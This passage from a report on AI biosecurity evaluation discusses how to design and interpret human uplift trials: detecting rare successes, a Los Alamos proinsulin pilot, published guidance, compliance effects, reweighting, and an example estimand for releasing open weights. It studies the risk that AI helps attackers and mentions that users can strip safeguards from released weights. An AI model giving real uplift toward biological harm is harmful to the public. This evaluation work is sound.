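Safety decisions may also need to consider the few people who gain most (the upper tail), because a single success could be catastrophic. Average scores can hide these people. Suppose a plan needs a score of 90 out of 100 to work. If AI raises everyone's score from 40 to 50, nobody has a working plan. If AI raises one person in ten from 40 to 95 and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is only 5.5 points, but 10% of people now have a working plan.

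Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the share of people who reach 90. That share is still an average, but it counts the successes that matter. Comparing the best performers from each arm is less useful, because they are different people and a larger arm tends to have a stronger top performer.

Detecting rare successes also requires a large sample. If AI would enable 1% of people to succeed, an arm of 77 people, the size of Active Site's AI arm, has a 46% chance of including none of them. Even if nobody in the arm succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8%.

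### Describing what people do

The researchers behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* would put less weight on success rates. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five, chosen at random, had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try again. The results depend on what counts as success:

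| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all the steps on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points |
| Finished all the steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points |
| Produced proinsulin, confirmed by a laboratory test, within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points |

Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. The researchers oppose significance tests for such studies and argue that observations of how people use AI should count as much as success rates.

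The researchers' own observations support this. During the study's design, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, which often told them to press red buttons that did not exist. In the final study, o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. Neither problem would be visible in a success rate. If mistakes about buttons were holding people back, a model that knew the equipment could provide much more uplift. The observations also suggested that, as a safeguard, models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

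But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of Δp, which descriptions cannot replace. An imprecise estimate is still useful if its interval reflects the full uncertainty, and it does not require a significance test. The pilot's success rates are a weak basis for such an estimate because experts helped participants who got stuck.

The researchers' rule for choosing a sample size is also unconvincing. They suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have about 100 people to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the chance of succeeding. Even if AI enabled 1% of people to succeed, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them. The group would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

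### When the decision cannot be reversed

The best choice of users depends partly on whether the developer can tighten the safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, so it can start with realistic users and repeat the trial as they become more skilled. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test the models released in between, but warns that this does not work for releases that companies cannot roll back. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so before publication it should also test well-trained users with the safeguards removed.

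In both cases, researchers should report results for different groups separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends, because groups differ in more than individual skill. Organised groups can pool their knowledge and equipment, so a trial in which everyone works alone does not estimate the effect on a team. Insiders can bypass some safeguards. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them.

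### What the published guidance requires

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners and identified nine challenges for uplift studies: choosing realistic tasks, choosing a control condition, recruiting the right people, differences in AI skills, models that change during a study, interference between participants, participants' expectations, poor documentation, and applying results to later models. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median sample of 110 people. Only one practitioner worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside those companies. The interviews also show what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how much each difficulty biases the results.

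Changes to the model are the challenge most specific to AI. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was preparing its study. If the model changes for everyone during a trial, the trial estimates the effect of access to a changing product. The control condition can also change between studies, as when each new model is compared with the one before. If each release adds 3 points, no single comparison looks alarming, but ten releases add 30 points. One practitioner called this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by comparing each model both with what attackers already have and with a fixed earlier baseline.

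*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines that cover most parts of an estimand, but its treatment of compliance needs work. It makes the intention-to-treat effect (ITT) the main result and the effect on compliers a "sensitivity check". A sensitivity check tests whether an answer holds under different assumptions, but the effect on compliers answers a different question. An appendix rightly distinguishes the two effects, but it describes the second as the effect on people who used the AI, who can include always-takers as well as compliers.

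The guidelines also suggest that researchers might define compliance as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. With that definition, dividing the ITT by the difference in compliance would inflate the estimate, as the strict definition of a Microsoft 365 Copilot user did. Researchers can avoid this by also following the advice to track partial compliance.

The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. A trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold makes false claims that AI helps less likely, but in a trial of dangerous uses, missing a real effect may be worse than reporting a false one.

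*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests. Developers must state which attackers they are worried about, which safeguards were on, and what results would have changed their conclusions. They must also say how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they publish the weights. This forecast partly addresses the problem of practice. For uplift trials, STREAM offers only preliminary advice.

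| Part of the estimand | The 33 guidelines | STREAM | Paskov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Define the target population and compare the sample with it | Name the type of attacker; describe the participants | Match participants to the question; account for their AI skills |
| Treatment and comparison | Specify the AI system and justify the control condition | Give the model version, safeguards and baseline | Fix the model version; state the control and the baseline |
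| Outcome | Choose one main outcome in advance | Explain what the test measures and what results would cause concern | Develop shared tasks and measure progress on parts of them |
| Non-use and refusals | Report the ITT and the effect on compliers; no rule for refusals | Report steps against non-compliance; no choice between access and use | Monitor and encourage compliance; no choice between access and use |
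| Scale | Original units and a standardised effect size, with intervals | A summary statistic with its uncertainty | Not specified |

None of the three requires an estimate of how many attackers of each kind there are or how much harm each successful attack would do. A trial could follow all this guidance and still leave a developer unable to calculate the expected added harm.

### Getting closer to the effect that matters

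In the report's first worked example, the average treatment effect (ATE) was 12 percentage points, but the trial's data allowed anything from −4 to +56. Researchers could narrow this range by adding an arm that blocks AI completely and another that requires it. With the success rates from that example, the results would be:

| Arm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AI blocked | 27% |
| Participants told not to use AI | 30% |
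| AI offered | 38% |
| AI required | 39% |

The difference between "offered" and "told not to" is the ITT of 8 points, and between "required" and "blocked" it is the ATE of 12. Requiring AI adds only 1 point over offering it, because only the never-takers change their behaviour, and they are half the sample and gain 2 points each.

This works only if the requirement and the block succeed for everyone and nobody leaves because of them. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners have suggested using restricted laptops and blocking websites to keep the control group away from AI. Requiring use is harder, because a never-taker may open the assistant and ignore its answers. People may also refuse to join at all, as many developers did in METR's late-2025 experiment.

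Paying people to follow their assignment is a milder option. Suppose payment turns half of the never-takers into compliers. Compliers then make up 65% of the sample instead of 40%. The ITT rises only from 8 to 8.5 points, and the local average treatment effect (LATE) falls from 20 to about 13, because the new compliers gain little from AI. The range of possible ATEs narrows from 60 points to 35. Both arms should receive the same payment, and it should not depend on success at the task. Paskov and colleagues warn that rewarding good performance can encourage the control group to cheat.

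If many people still ignore their assignment, researchers should report both the ITT and the LATE, along with the share of compliers and their average traits. A developer worried about skilled attackers could then see whether the compliers were mostly beginners.

Researchers can also reweight a trial's results to resemble a target population. Suppose that AI adds 2 points for people without laboratory experience and 12 for people with it. If 70% of the participants have no experience, the average effect in the trial is 5 points. If only 20% of likely attackers have no experience, the reweighted effect is

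0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 points.

Reweighting assumes that experienced attackers would gain as much on average as experienced participants. Attackers might gain more if they are more determined or better at using AI, and reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. It also assumes that the model, the task and the working conditions are the same for both populations.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then relies heavily on the few participants who resemble the target population. With these weights, a trial of 200 people provides about as much information as one of 91 people drawn from the target population. Researchers also do not know the true mix of attackers, so they should show the result for several plausible mixes.

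Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the trial. Suppose that 10% of likely attackers are virologists, that the trial included none, and that the reweighted effect for everyone else is 10 percentage points. The effect on virologists could be from −100 to +100 points, so the overall effect lies between −1 and +19 points. If AI never turns a success into a failure, the overall effect lies between +9 and +19 points.

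Such a range can still settle a decision. A developer who would withhold the model if the effect exceeded 5 points already has an answer, provided that AI lowers no one's chances and sampling error is small, but one whose limit was 15 points would need to study virologists.

### A model estimand

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model called M. It cannot reverse the decision, and users could remove the safeguards, so the trial should give well-trained participants a version of M without safeguards. The control group should have the strongest model that is already public, because attackers could use it anyway. The developer could define the estimand like this:

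> The population is adults who have a biology degree but have never worked with viruses. They represent individual attackers with similar training, not teams, novices or virologists. The treatment is receiving version 1.0 of M without safeguards, and the comparison is receiving the strongest open-weight model available on 1 March 2027. Both groups also have the internet, the same laboratory and 40 hours of training in using their model. The outcome is completing a harmless three-stage laboratory procedure within twelve weeks, in any number of attempts. A test of the final sample must confirm success. Everyone counts in their randomly assigned group, even if they ignore their model, meet a refusal or switch to another model. Anyone who leaves without succeeding counts as a failure. The summary measure is the success rate with M minus the success rate with the other model, in percentage points,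 with a 95% confidence interval.
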